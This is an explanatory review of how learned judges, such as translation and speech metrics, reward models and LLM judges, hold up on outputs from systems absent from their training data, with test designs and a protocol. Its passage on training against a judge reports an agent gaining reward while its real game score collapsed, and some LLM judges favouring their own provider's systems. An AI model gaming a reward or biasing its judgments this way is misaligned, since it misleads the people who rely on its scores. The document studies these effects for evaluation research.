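# Do learned judges generalize to outputs from systems absent from their training data?

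## What is a learned judge, and when is a system new to it?

A learned judge is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems, such as translations, video clips, solutions to math problems or chat replies. The system that produces the outputs is called the generator. Developers use learned judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and because simple formulas, such as counting the words a translation shares with a human one, miss much of what people care about. They use the scores to compare systems, to pick the best of several drafts, and as the reward when training new models.

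A judge's training data ends at some date, and new generators keep appearing after it. The judge is worth using on their outputs only if its scores still match ground-truth labels (verdicts from people, an answer key or an automatic checker), and its training does not guarantee that they will.

### Four kinds of judge

A learned metric predicts the rating a person would give. COMET-22, a metric for machine translation, takes a source sentence, a translation and a human reference translation, and returns a quality score. If the source is the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" and the translation is "I don't speak Spanish!", a good metric returns a low score. COMET-22 was trained on human ratings from the 2017 to 2019 contests at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, plus one other corpus (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation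 Evaluation Systems*). Metrics for speech, summaries and video are trained the same way on different ratings.

A reward model usually learns from preferences instead. A rater reads two answers to the same request, say two explanations of photosynthesis for a child, and marks the better one. The model learns from many such pairs to score any single answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described the arrangement that gave the model its name, in which people's feedback trains the reward model and its scores then train another system by trial and error.

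Verifiers judge only whether a solution is correct, and they learn from solutions labeled right or wrong. For example, a verifier might check whether a proposed route through a network of points visits every point once and returns to the start (a Hamiltonian cycle). *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines a verifier as a reward model that scores every correct response above every incorrect one by at least some fixed margin. A process reward model checks each step, so it can flag an error in line four of a ten-line proof.

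An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs by following a written prompt. The prompt in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) is typical. It shows a request and two unnamed responses, and asks for a brief justification and a final verdict of A, B or tie. Other prompts ask for a score for one output or a ranking of a whole list. These formats can give conflicting results (Li, Dong and colleagues, *LLMs-as-Judges*, 2024). A model may score one output 5 and another 4, then choose the second in a direct comparison. It may also choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Reward models score each response separately (*JudgeBench*, 2024), so they can't produce such a circle.

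Some LLM judges are used with only a prompt, while others are given extra training for the task. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write several judgments of each pair of answers, with explanations, and sorted them by whether they reached the known correct verdict. They then trained smaller models either to imitate the correct judgments or to favour them over the incorrect ones.

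The four kinds of judge overlap. MetricX-25, a learned metric, is a 12-billion-parameter language model that its developers trained further on human ratings. Any of the four can supply the reward for training.

### What the training asks for

For one pair of responses, the usual loss of a reward model is

−log sigmoid(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

Here x is the prompt, y+ the response the rater preferred, y− the one the rater rejected, and r the model's score. The sigmoid function turns the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's probability that a person would prefer y+. If the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all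 pairs.

The loss depends only on the gap between scores for the same prompt, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The loss also covers only the pairs in the training set. If the longer answer won most of those comparisons, a model that mostly measured length would achieve a fairly low loss, and the problem would stay hidden until it scored a new system whose long answers were bad.

### Accuracy and agreement

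Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the judge scores the better output higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. LLM judges that read two responses at once need a stricter measure, because their verdicts often depend on which response comes first. Consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. The two measures aren't comparable, because a judge that always chooses the first response gets 50% pairwise accuracy but 0% consistent accuracy, and one that flips a coin for each order gets 50% and 25%. Order still affects the verdicts of recent models. The five judges in Han and Kim's experiment gave the same verdict in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons.

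Both of these concern single outputs. People who compare systems often want something else, namely whether the judge's average scores put whole systems in the right order. This is system-level agreement, as opposed to output-level agreement. Suppose three systems each produce three outputs:

| System | People's scores | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80, 70 (average 80) | 79, 81, 80 (average 80) |
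| B | 70, 60, 50 (average 60) | 60, 59, 61 (average 60) |
| C | 50, 40, 30 (average 40) | 41, 39, 40 (average 40) |

The judge ranks the systems perfectly, but within each system it orders only four of nine pairs correctly, which is about chance. In effect, it identifies which system wrote an output and returns that system's average score. This works as long as the outputs come from A, B and C. The judge has no average to return for a new system D, and this problem can't be detected from its perfect ranking of the old systems.

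The result also depends on which outputs one compares. Lavie and colleagues measure output-level agreement between translations of the same source text. If the columns in the toy table line up by source text, the judge passes that test too, since A beats B and B beats C on every text. In real contests, the ranking of systems changes from text to text, so the same test would reveal the judge's fault.

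Conversely, a judge could rank the outputs within each system perfectly but add 50 points to every output from C, which would put C, the worst system, first.

Strong agreement at the system level doesn't guarantee strong agreement at the output level. In the 2025 WMT contest, GPT-4.1 with a plain grading prompt had the best system-level agreement of all judges (0.849 on a scale where 1 is perfect). At the output level it scored 0.489, below the 0.554 of chrF, an old formula that counts shared character sequences. That ordering may already be out of date. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a translation model, cites results from the 2026 contest in which LLM-based judges clearly beat chrF and COMET-22, though on a different output-level measure.

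Han and Kim measured both levels on the same 4,000 human-voted chat comparisons. Agreement on single verdicts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement is noise in the votes, since each comparison had only one voter. Agreement on rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (the share of system pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order), ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The judge with the highest verdict-level agreement was one of two that reached 0.89. Averaging cancels scattered errors but not errors that are all in the same direction.

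A high rank correlation can also make a judge look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on LLM judges for search engines, warns that adding more systems of varied quality raises the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. For example, ten systems form 45 pairs. A judge that reverses the order of the top three and gets everything else right misorders only three pairs, for a tau of 0.87. New systems tend to rank near the top, where this judge makes its errors.

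### New questions and new answers

Distribution shift is a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it later has to handle. Leike and colleagues noted that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in training, but that a reward model has to be accurate precisely on behaviour the trained system hasn't yet shown.

A judge's input consists of a question and one or more answers, and either can differ from the training data while the other stays similar. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested each kind of shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In the first test, they got new questions by training reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles. In the second, the only one about new systems, they kept the prompts of a chat dataset but had two versions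 of Llama 3 8B write new answers, with GPT-4 supplying the preference labels.

A test of a judge on new answers can also become a test on new questions. Singh and colleagues needed pairs with one right and one wrong answer from the same generator. Weak generators failed many hard questions in all 20 attempts, and strong ones solved many easy questions in all 20, so the two groups produced usable pairs for different sets of questions. To remove this difference, they kept only questions with usable pairs from both groups.

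*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also measures calibration under both shifts, meaning whether a judge is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. This matters because if a judge becomes less accurate but stays as confident, its users can't tell from its confidence that anything has changed.

### Five ways to be new

A system is unseen if none of its outputs were in the judge's training data. This definition covers very different cases, and judges are likely to make different errors in each.

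The mildest case is another system of a familiar kind, such as a chat model of the same size and generation as those in the training data but from a different company. Its outputs overlap heavily with the judge's training data, so the judge will probably make somewhat more errors, in both directions. The main danger is that the judge relies on authorship, as in the toy table. Singh and colleagues guarded against this by taking both answers in each pair from the same generator, so the judge could not use differences in house style.

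A system built by a new method can make mistakes that earlier systems rarely made. When language models replaced earlier translation systems, wordy answers and output in the wrong language became more common. At WMT 2025, some systems translating from English wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic, or used Modern Standard Arabic when it required Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well judges could identify catastrophic translations, which they defined as those that people rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater scored 86% on a measure that balances catches against false alarms. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and COMET-22 scored 42%, even with the best cut-off for each. In such cases, a judge typically overrates outputs with a defect that its training data seldom penalised.

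Training a system against a judge makes the judge's errors favour that system. Any judge overrates some outputs and underrates others, and a generator rewarded for high scores drifts towards the overrated ones. Leike and colleagues reproduce an early case from Atari games, in which an agent trained on a frozen reward model kept gaining reward while its game score collapsed. Such training is now common in translation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that developers had optimised some entries for the metrics used in the ranking, and that some had used the contest's LLM judging method as their reward model. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have had such training, COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed.

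Novelty can also depend on which other systems are being compared. Suppose a judge ranks five chat models, four of which share its developer or lineage. If it favours text that resembles its own, the fifth model drops in the ranking with no change in its quality. This error would disappear if none of the five were related to the judge. Han and Kim found a similar pattern. Three of their five judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, favoured their own provider's systems more than human voters did, and all five underrated the systems of Mistral and Alibaba.

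The last case is a system more capable than the judge, or than the systems whose outputs the judge was trained on. These conditions can occur separately. For example, Singh and colleagues trained one judge from Mistral-Small-24B, whose own test results place it among their stronger generators. When they trained it on weaker models' answers and tested it on stronger models' answers, the judge was about as capable as the systems it graded, and only its training examples came from weaker models. A judge that is less capable than the system it grades may mark down correct work it can't follow and miss subtle errors.

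How serious this is depends on whether checking is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues based their programme on the assumption that it is for many tasks. In an example from Razin and colleagues, a reward model made from a small language model separated real Hamiltonian cycles from false ones in 99.3% of test pairs, although the same model failed to produce a single correct cycle. But that task has a precise rule for correctness, which legal memos and research plans lack.

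Actual releases mix these cases. A new chat model may be stronger than its predecessors, use a new training method and be trained partly with an LLM judge. If a judge is less accurate on its outputs, the drop alone doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

### Where "unseen" blurs

If a judge's training set is known, anyone can check whether a system is unseen. COMET-22 was trained on ratings from particular contests, which didn't include any translation system from 2025. A small complication is that COMET-22 was built on a general language model already trained on a large amount of text. Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own experiments, because the pretraining data of their base models isn't public.

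A prompted LLM judge has no separate set of ratings to inspect, so whether a system is new to it depends entirely on its general training data. Its pretraining text probably includes outputs of many chat models, which people have posted online for years, but outsiders can't say which models or how much. Training on a model's answers without grades may teach a judge the style but not which answers are good. Sometimes the grades are public too. The chat comparisons that Han and Kim used came from a 2025 release that included the human votes. Several of their judges are newer than that release, so they could have been trained on both the responses and the votes.

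Release dates only partly show whether a system is new to a judge. A system released after the judge's training ended can't have contributed to the judge's training data, but its predecessors could have, and a new version often writes much like the last one.

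## How is a judge tested on systems it has never seen?

To test a judge on unseen systems, researchers need ground-truth labels for those systems' outputs. They can remove one system or several at once from the training data, train on older or weaker systems and test on newer or stronger ones, or keep a finished judge unchanged and wait for new systems to appear. Waiting comes closest to real use, but a bad result is hard to explain because so much changes in the meantime.

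### Leaving one system out

Suppose a dataset has human ratings of outputs from K systems. The tester trains K judges, each with a different system left out, and measures how well each judge agrees with the human ratings of the omitted system's outputs. This needs no new ratings, but people will normally use a judge trained on all K systems, which this procedure never tests. The omitted system also comes from the same period and dataset as the others, so the test covers only systems that are mildly new to the judge.

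ADEM, an early learned metric for chatbots, shows how the test works and how easily people can misread it. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues built it to rate replies in Twitter conversations from 1 to 5 (*Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, 2017). They collected 4,104 replies to 1,026 conversations from four sources: TF-IDF, which retrieved existing replies by matching words; the Dual Encoder, which retrieved them with a neural network; HRED, a neural network that wrote its own replies; and crowd workers. Each reply got one human rating.

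ADEM converts the conversation, a human reference reply and the reply to be rated into vectors c, r and r̂, and computes

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

Training on the ratings sets the matrices M and N, and the constants α and β bring the initial scores into the range 1 to 5. A reply scores high if its transformed vector aligns with the vectors of the conversation and the reference.

With all four sources in its training data, ADEM had a Spearman correlation of 0.428 with human ratings on new conversations. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.) BLEU, a formula that counts shared word sequences, reached about 0.06 at best. Lowe and colleagues then removed each source from the training data in turn:

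| Source removed from training | Correlation on the whole test set | Correlation on the removed source only |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.406 | 0.186 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.364 | 0.026 |
| HRED | 0.393 | 0.151 |
| Crowd workers | 0.292 | 0.216 |
| Average | 0.364 | 0.145 |
| A random 25% of the data | 0.378 | not given |

Lowe and colleagues concluded that ADEM generalizes to every source except the Dual Encoder. They also noted that the average of 0.364 is close to the 0.378 that ADEM reached when trained without a random quarter of its data.

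That comparison is weak evidence, because about three quarters of the whole test set comes from sources the judge had trained on. A judge can also get a good correlation on the whole test set just by telling the sources apart, since people rated the crowd workers' replies highest, HRED's next and the retrieved replies lowest. The right-hand column is the real test, and its correlations are low. Each is based on about 154 replies, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.16. Only the correlations for TF-IDF and the crowd workers are clearly above zero, and the Dual Encoder's is not reliably different from the others.

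The drop in correlation from 0.364 to 0.145 also doesn't show that novelty was the cause, because correlations shrink when the ratings cover a narrow range. For example, if a judge's score is the true rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and the true ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation is 0.60. If one source produces replies of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation within that source is 0.24, even though the judge is just as accurate.

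Separating the two explanations would require ADEM's correlation within each source when that source was in the training data, which the table doesn't include. If an ADEM trained on the Dual Encoder's replies also had a correlation near 0.03 on them, novelty would not explain the failure.

### Two formulas and a baseline

The same problem occurs throughout machine learning. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, illustrates it with a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. The model trains on European fields and does worse on North American ones. But the North American photographs may simply be harder, for example if the wheat there grows more densely, and then a model trained on North American fields would also do poorly on them. A fair test compares two models with different training data on the same photographs. Here the shift did matter, since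 adding some of the new fields to the training data raised accuracy on new fields from 49.6% to 63.3%.

A model can do badly on a group even when it was trained on that group. *WILDS* describes a dataset of police stops in New York, where the task is to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon really had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, and training models specifically on those groups and locations didn't help, probably because their data was noisier.

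For judges, let A(train, test) be the accuracy of a judge trained on one group of systems and tested on another. Then

drop on new systems = A(old, new) − A(old, old)

matched-training gap = A(new, new) − A(old, new)

The drop is the change in accuracy that users of an old judge will see when new systems arrive, so it is negative if accuracy falls. The matched-training gap is the accuracy they could gain by training on the new systems' outputs instead. Singh and colleagues call these FutureProof and RefreshAdvantage, respectively.

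The base model, given only a prompt and not yet trained as a judge, is also a useful baseline. It has learned nothing from either group's labels, so if its accuracy also falls on the new answers, they are probably harder to judge.

Two judges from the experiment by Singh and colleagues show why one number isn't enough. The "old" systems are the experiment's weaker generators, and the "new" systems are its stronger ones. All figures are consistent accuracy, in percent, on math questions that weren't in the training data.

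| | Mistral 24B, trained to favour correct judgments over incorrect ones | Llama 3.1 8B, trained to imitate correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on old, tested on old | 68.56 | 46.06 |
| Trained on old, tested on new | 65.36 | 41.91 |
| Trained on new, tested on new | 69.73 | 42.21 |
| Drop on new systems | −3.20 | −4.15 |
| Matched-training gap | +4.37 | +0.30 |
| Change for the untrained model | −2.72 | −3.03 |

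Retraining would help the Mistral judge more, even though the Llama judge has the larger drop. Training on the new answers would gain the Mistral judge 4.37 points but the Llama judge only 0.30, which is well within the noise for a test of 2,500 pairs. Most of the Llama judge's drop probably comes from harder answers, so someone choosing one judge to retrain by the size of the drop alone would pick the wrong one.

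A small gap might mean that novelty does little harm, or that the training method extracts little from any data. A three-point drop also means something different for an untrained model at 41% than for a trained one at 69%, so subtracting the untrained model's drop from the trained model's gives only a rough estimate of the harm from novelty.

The main difficulty in measuring the matched-training gap is getting enough labels, because the second judge needs as much training data from the new systems as the first had from the old ones. *WILDS* suggests a version that needs fewer new labels, which replaces only part of the old training set with new examples and keeps its size the same. This tends to understate the gap, since the second judge has to fit the old and new systems at once.

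### Holding out several systems at once

A test set made up of unseen systems can still overlap with the training data in other ways. A metric for synthetic speech, for example, might have learned the voice of one speaker, the difficulty of one sentence or one listener's tendency to give high ratings. If these also appear in the test set, the metric will look better than it is.

In *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021) designed a split that keeps some systems out of the training data. MOS, the mean opinion score, is the average rating that listeners give a recording. Their main dataset has 7,106 clips from 187 sources, with eight ratings per clip. They held out six systems, one speaker, eight listeners and five texts for the test set, and the same numbers for a development set used to tune the models. They filled the rest of both sets with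 clips chosen at random from the remaining data.

A random split can easily put most of the bad systems on one side. Cooper and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 candidate splits, compared the distributions of ratings and listener disagreement in each part with those in the full dataset, and kept the split with the closest match. This reduces the range problem in the ADEM table, although the six new systems might still differ from the rest in quality.

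The test set mixes familiar and new cases, so the researchers could compare prediction errors on clips from new systems with those on clips from familiar systems, and do the same for speakers and texts. This can show which kind of novelty goes with larger errors. But like the drop, this comparison uses different clips, and the new systems' clips may be harder for any judge to rate.

Testing several systems also makes it possible to check whether a judge systematically overrates some of them. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, pool the outputs of all systems and fit one curve f that converts metric scores into human ratings. For each system k they then compute

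deviation(k) = average of f(metric score) − average human rating

A positive value means that the metric overrates the system. The human ratings subtract points for errors, so a perfect translation scores zero. On 15 Chinese-to-English systems from 2023, the learned translation metric XCOMET underrated the best system by 0.8 points and overrated the worst by 2.0, which lifted the worst system from 15th place to 12th. The same XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to a human rating of about −5 for the best system and −10 for the worst.

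A correlation computed within one system can't reveal this kind of error, so even high figures in the right-hand column of the ADEM table wouldn't have guaranteed that ADEM could rank a new chatbot against old ones.

### Splitting by date or strength

Systems held out at random are about as good, on average, as those in the training data, but new systems are usually better. A tester can imitate this by training the judge on systems released before some date and testing it on later ones, or by training it on systems that do the task worse and testing it on those that do it better.

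Singh and colleagues split the generators by strength. The weak generators solved 17% to 26% of olympiad-style math problems per attempt, and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%. No model fell in between, so any cut-off in that gap would have produced the same split. The strong models were also generally newer. A split like this can show whether judges have trouble with newer, stronger generators, but not whether the cause is the generators' strength, age, size or training method.

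The range of quality in the training data also matters. *LCEval* (2020) describes a learned metric for image captions, with separate versions trained on the captions of three systems. Training only on good captions made the metric worse at telling machine-written captions apart, and including captions from bad systems helped. A judge trained on old systems could therefore do badly because the systems were old or because their outputs covered too little of the quality scale. Running the split in both directions, as Singh and colleagues did, helps show whether the problem is specific to stronger systems.

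### Freezing the judge and waiting

All these designs use systems that already exist when the tester splits the data. The alternative is to freeze the judge, wait for developers to release new systems, and collect ratings of their outputs. Only this design includes kinds of errors nobody had thought of when the judge was built. The WMT translation contests provide such tests every year, as the 2025 contest did for COMET-22.

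Researchers have informally tested ADEM in this way. In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, Ryan Lowe recalled that several researchers tried ADEM on their own datasets in the year after publication and found that it didn't work very well. On the website ML Retrospectives, Lowe called its generalization "quite poor" and described a test that the original paper had left out, in which ADEM's scores had no correlation with human ratings on Twitter data from an earlier project. This result doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the failure, because computer science students had rated the Twitter data, whereas crowd workers had rated ADEM's training data.

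A judge can be tested by waiting for new systems, but by the time they arrive, the questions, the raters and their instructions have often changed too. Cooper and colleagues tried their speech metrics, without further training, on three other listening tests. Two were in Chinese and Japanese, and the third asked listeners how likely it was that a clip came from a human. If a metric does badly on tests like these, the new speech systems are only one possible reason.

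Waiting is also slow, but some useful checks need no new system. One is to alter outputs in ways that have a known effect on quality. A student sent Lowe the results of such a check, with 84 handmade replies. ADEM gave short replies an average of 3.5 whether or not they were relevant, and gave long relevant replies 3.1. Lowe traced this to poorly paid crowd workers, who had written the shortest acceptable replies they could, so short replies had high ratings in the training data. Testing on a left-out source can miss a shortcut like this, because the shortcut may work just as well on that source.

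In *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues ran a larger version on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM gave them an average of 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. Reversing the word order left the average at 2.75. Answering every conversation with "fantastic! how are you?" raised the average to 3.18.

### Other ways a test can mislead

Besides harder outputs and changed raters, several factors can make a judge look much better or worse on new systems than it is.

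Testing a judge on questions from its training data inflates its score. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the Mistral judge trained on old systems scored 68.56% on those systems' answers to new questions, but 76.57% on their new answers to questions from training. That difference is more than twice its drop on new systems. The judge scored 72.16% on new systems' answers to questions from training, and comparing this with the 68.56% would wrongly suggest that it was better on new systems. Lowe and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping every test conversation out of ADEM's training data.

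A judge can score above chance on pairs that mix two generators by recognizing style alone. Suppose one generator solves 70% of problems and another solves 40%, independently of each other, and the tester keeps only the problems that exactly one of them solved. The stronger generator is right in 78% of those pairs (0.42 out of 0.54), so a judge that always picks its style scores 78% without checking any math. If both answers come from the same generator, this strategy scores 50%. However, single-generator pairs don't test whether the judge can compare two different systems fairly, which it must do to rank them.

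System-level results are almost meaningless when they come from only a few systems. Lowe and colleagues reported a system-level correlation of 0.954 for ADEM, but they computed it from four points, one for each source, and all four sources were in the training data. A standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.1 to nearly 1. Collecting more outputs per system doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few systems. If a judge's drop in performance on unseen systems varies between systems with a standard deviation of five points, the average drop over six systems has a standard error of about two points, even with a million outputs from each.

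The choice of test systems also matters, because pairs of systems that differ widely in quality are easy to rank and inflate the system-level correlation. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the systems used to test summary metrics typically differ this widely.

Finally, a new system may resemble systems in the training data. Both of ADEM's retrieval systems returned text written by people, so removing one of them left similar text from the other and from the crowd workers. HRED seems to be the only system unlike the rest, and Lowe and colleagues were surprised that ADEM handled its replies. But they had pretrained ADEM's text encoder as part of VHRED, an extension of HRED. Singh and colleagues' strong group includes successors of models in the weak group, such as Gemma 3, which succeeded Gemma 2, so their results may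 understate the drop for an unrelated system.

A judge can also look more accurate than it is when the systems it compares are related to each other. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) found that automatic metrics were better at ranking a translation system against its own improved version than at ranking systems from different teams. The difference was large for BLEU and much smaller for CometKiwi, a learned metric.

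### A protocol

Someone who wants to know whether a judge will work on new systems could proceed as follows.

1. Decide what the judge is for. If it will rank systems, measure system-level agreement and each system's deviation. If it will choose among drafts from one system, measure accuracy on pairs from that system.

2. List every system in the judge's training data, along with its developer, base model and predecessors. Hold out whole families, and choose at least some new systems that have no relatives on the list.

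3. Write or collect questions that the judge hasn't trained on, and have both old and new systems answer all of them. Ten new systems with 100 answers each are more informative than two with 500 each.

4. Get ground-truth labels for old and new answers together. If people do the rating, use the same raters and instructions, shuffle the answers and hide the system names. Cooper and colleagues had listeners re-rate clips from contests going back to 2008 in a single test, because ratings from separate tests aren't directly comparable.

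5. Build pairs in which both answers come from the same generator. If the judge will also compare different systems, make a separate set of mixed pairs and report it separately.

6. Run three versions of the judge on the same test answers: the base model with only a prompt, the judge trained on old systems, and one trained on the same amount of data from new systems. Keep the test questions out of both training sets. If new labels are scarce, replace part of the old training data instead. For a judge that is only ever prompted, there is no matched version to train, but a second human rater can show whether people also agree less on the new answers.

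7. Report the drop, the matched-training gap and the change in the baseline, with results for each system as well as the average. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole systems, not just single answers.

8. Save the exact judge and repeat the test when new systems appear. After retraining, rescore the old systems too, since *LCEval* warns that a metric's scores have little absolute meaning if its developers keep retraining it.

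## Do quality metrics for speech, translation and video hold up on newer systems?

Contests for speech and translation metrics collect new human ratings almost every year, so these metrics have been tested on new systems more often than most other learned judges. They usually rank new systems in roughly the right order, but their scores for single outputs are less reliable, and they have sometimes failed badly on systems built with a new method.

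### Speech: the 2021 experiment

Cooper and colleagues built their best speech metrics from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that had learned general features of speech from unlabeled recordings. They trained it further to predict listeners' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Their main dataset covers 187 systems. On its test set, the small version's predictions had a Spearman correlation with the ratings of 0.87 for single clips and 0.94 for whole systems.

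They then tried the metric on three outside listening tests, first unchanged and then after further training on a third of each test's data, with one or two systems left out. The table shows the small version's results on single clips. The errors are mean squared errors, so an error of 1 means the metric typically misses by about one point.

| Outside test | Correlation, unchanged | Correlation after further training | Error on all test clips after further training | Error on held-out systems |
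|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, "human or machine?" | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Japanese | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In the Chinese test, the typical error was about 0.6 points over all clips but 0.9 points on the held-out systems. The error on new sentences was only 0.26. In the English and Chinese tests, all six metrics that Cooper and colleagues tried had significantly larger errors on new systems than on familiar ones.

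In the Japanese test, the held-out system was mostly no harder to score than systems the metric had been trained on. Each system combined an acoustic model, which turns text into a description of the sound, with a vocoder, which turns that description into audio. Cooper and colleagues think the held-out system was no harder because only the combination was new, and both of its parts appeared in other systems in the training data.

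The evidence is limited because the three test sets contain only five held-out systems in total, and some of these may simply be hard to rate.

### The VoiceMOS contests

In the VoiceMOS Challenge, teams submit speech metrics and the organizers compare the metrics' predictions with listeners' ratings. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper et al., 2022) reported a top system-level correlation of 0.939 on the English data from the 2021 experiment. In a second track, on Chinese speech, the top correlation was 0.979, although teams had only 136 rated Chinese clips to train on.

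The 2022 results were mixed on whether new systems are harder to rate, though later reports on the contest cite them as evidence that they are. In the English track, none of the 21 teams had significantly larger errors on new systems, and only one of the organizers' baselines did, the wav2vec metric from 2021. New listeners were a much more common problem, affecting 16 teams. In the Chinese track, new systems were harder for four of the 15 teams and two of the three baselines. That track used the same Chinese listening test as the 2021 experiment, so it is not independent evidence.

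The next contest was stricter. Teams had to rate French speech and converted singing voices before any listener had done so, and a third track covered noisy speech that software had cleaned up. Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023*, reported these system-level correlations:

| Task | Best team | Average team |
|---|---|---|
| French, main voice | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| French, second voice | 0.91 | 0.50 |
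| Singing | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Noisy and cleaned-up speech | 0.95 | 0.63 |

A different team won each task, and nobody could have known the winners in advance, so someone choosing a metric before seeing any ratings should expect performance closer to the average. Two of the leading metrics from 2022, entered unchanged, had correlations above 0.5 on the main French voice but below 0.35 on the second. The second voice's recordings had more echo, which may have contributed to the lower correlations.

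The noisy-speech task comes closest to isolating the effect of new systems, because teams had rated training data for the task. The test set contained three familiar noise-removal methods and two new ones, CMGAN and DEMUCS. Several teams overrated both new methods when the background noise was babble (other people talking), and several underrated CMGAN with other kinds of noise. A constant correction for each new method would therefore not have fixed the scores. The best team still reached 0.95, but that figure covers 97 combinations of method, noise type and noise level, many of which are probably easy to order by the amount of noise alone.

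### When all the systems are good

Developers usually want to compare a new system with the best existing ones, not with a mix of good and bad ones. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of comparison by keeping only the highest-rated of the 187 systems and using new ratings from listeners who had heard only those systems.

The 2021 wav2vec metric had a system-level correlation of 0.921 in the 2022 English track. The correlation fell to 0.745 on the top quarter of systems and 0.609 on the top eighth. New systems can't explain most of this fall, because the audio came from the dataset on which the metric was trained, and that training data included all the systems that teams found hardest to rank. The fall shows how much agreement a metric can lose just because the systems are close in quality.

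The metric's absolute scores were also off. Its squared error for whole systems was 0.148 in 2022 but 0.998 on the top quarter, which means it typically missed by about one point. Listeners who hear only good systems still tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, so the same clip can get a 4 in one test and a 3 in another.

One team did far better, with 0.943 on the top quarter and 0.952 on the top eighth. Its metric combined a neural network with a search for similar clips that people had already rated. But the contest used old audio, and teams could train on the original ratings, so the search may have found the test clips. The result is weak evidence of how well the method would rank systems that nobody has rated.

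The 2025 contest included a task in which every generator was new. Teams trained models on natural recordings of speech, music and other sounds, then used them to rate the output of 36 synthetic systems. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025*, found that most teams beat a baseline trained on 500 hours of rated audio, although most of them used only the 2,950 natural recordings in the official dataset. A larger training set without the new systems was evidently not enough to give the baseline an advantage on synthetic audio.

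*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested direct comparisons. Six recent speech enhancement systems, which clean up recordings, each processed the same 840 recordings. Listeners rated the results one at a time and compared them in pairs. The best output-level correlation was 0.779 for single ratings but 0.487 for comparisons.

The difference makes sense because some recordings start out much worse than others, and detecting that improves a metric's results on single ratings. In a comparison, both clips come from the same recording, so only the difference between the two systems is left. The metrics did better when listeners heard a large difference. The team with the best results on comparisons subtracted one clip's predicted rating from the other's.

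In another 2026 track, the organizers gave an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the same instructions as the listeners and asked it how well synthetic speech expressed an intended emotion. Most teams' trained metrics beat Gemini, and the best metric reached a correlation of 0.785.

### Translation: a new kind of system

Zouhar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) measured the matched-training gap directly for translation. In *Poor Man's Quality Estimation*, they trained a model to predict a translation's BLEU score without the human reference translation that BLEU needs. They trained it on 500,000 English-to-German translations from one system and tested it on four other systems' translations of the same data. For comparison, they also trained a separate predictor on each of those four systems.

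The predictor used the text and some extra features, such as the translation system's confidence in its output. A second version used only the text. The table shows correlations with the true BLEU scores, in percent.

| System being scored | Predictor trained on the original system | Predictor trained on this system | Matched-training gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT16 convolutional network | 54.2 | 57.3 | 3.1 |
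| WMT16 transformer | 54.2 | 57.1 | 2.9 |
| WMT17 convolutional network | 58.7 | 60.8 | 2.1 |
| T5-small | 19.8 | 72.9 | 53.1 |
| T5-small, text only | 43.8 | 70.9 | 27.1 |

The predictor lost only 2 to 3 points on the first three systems, which are dedicated translation systems like the original one. It nearly failed on T5-small, a general language model that translates when prompted. T5-small's confidence values were probably very different from those of the original system, since leaving out the extra features roughly halved the gap.

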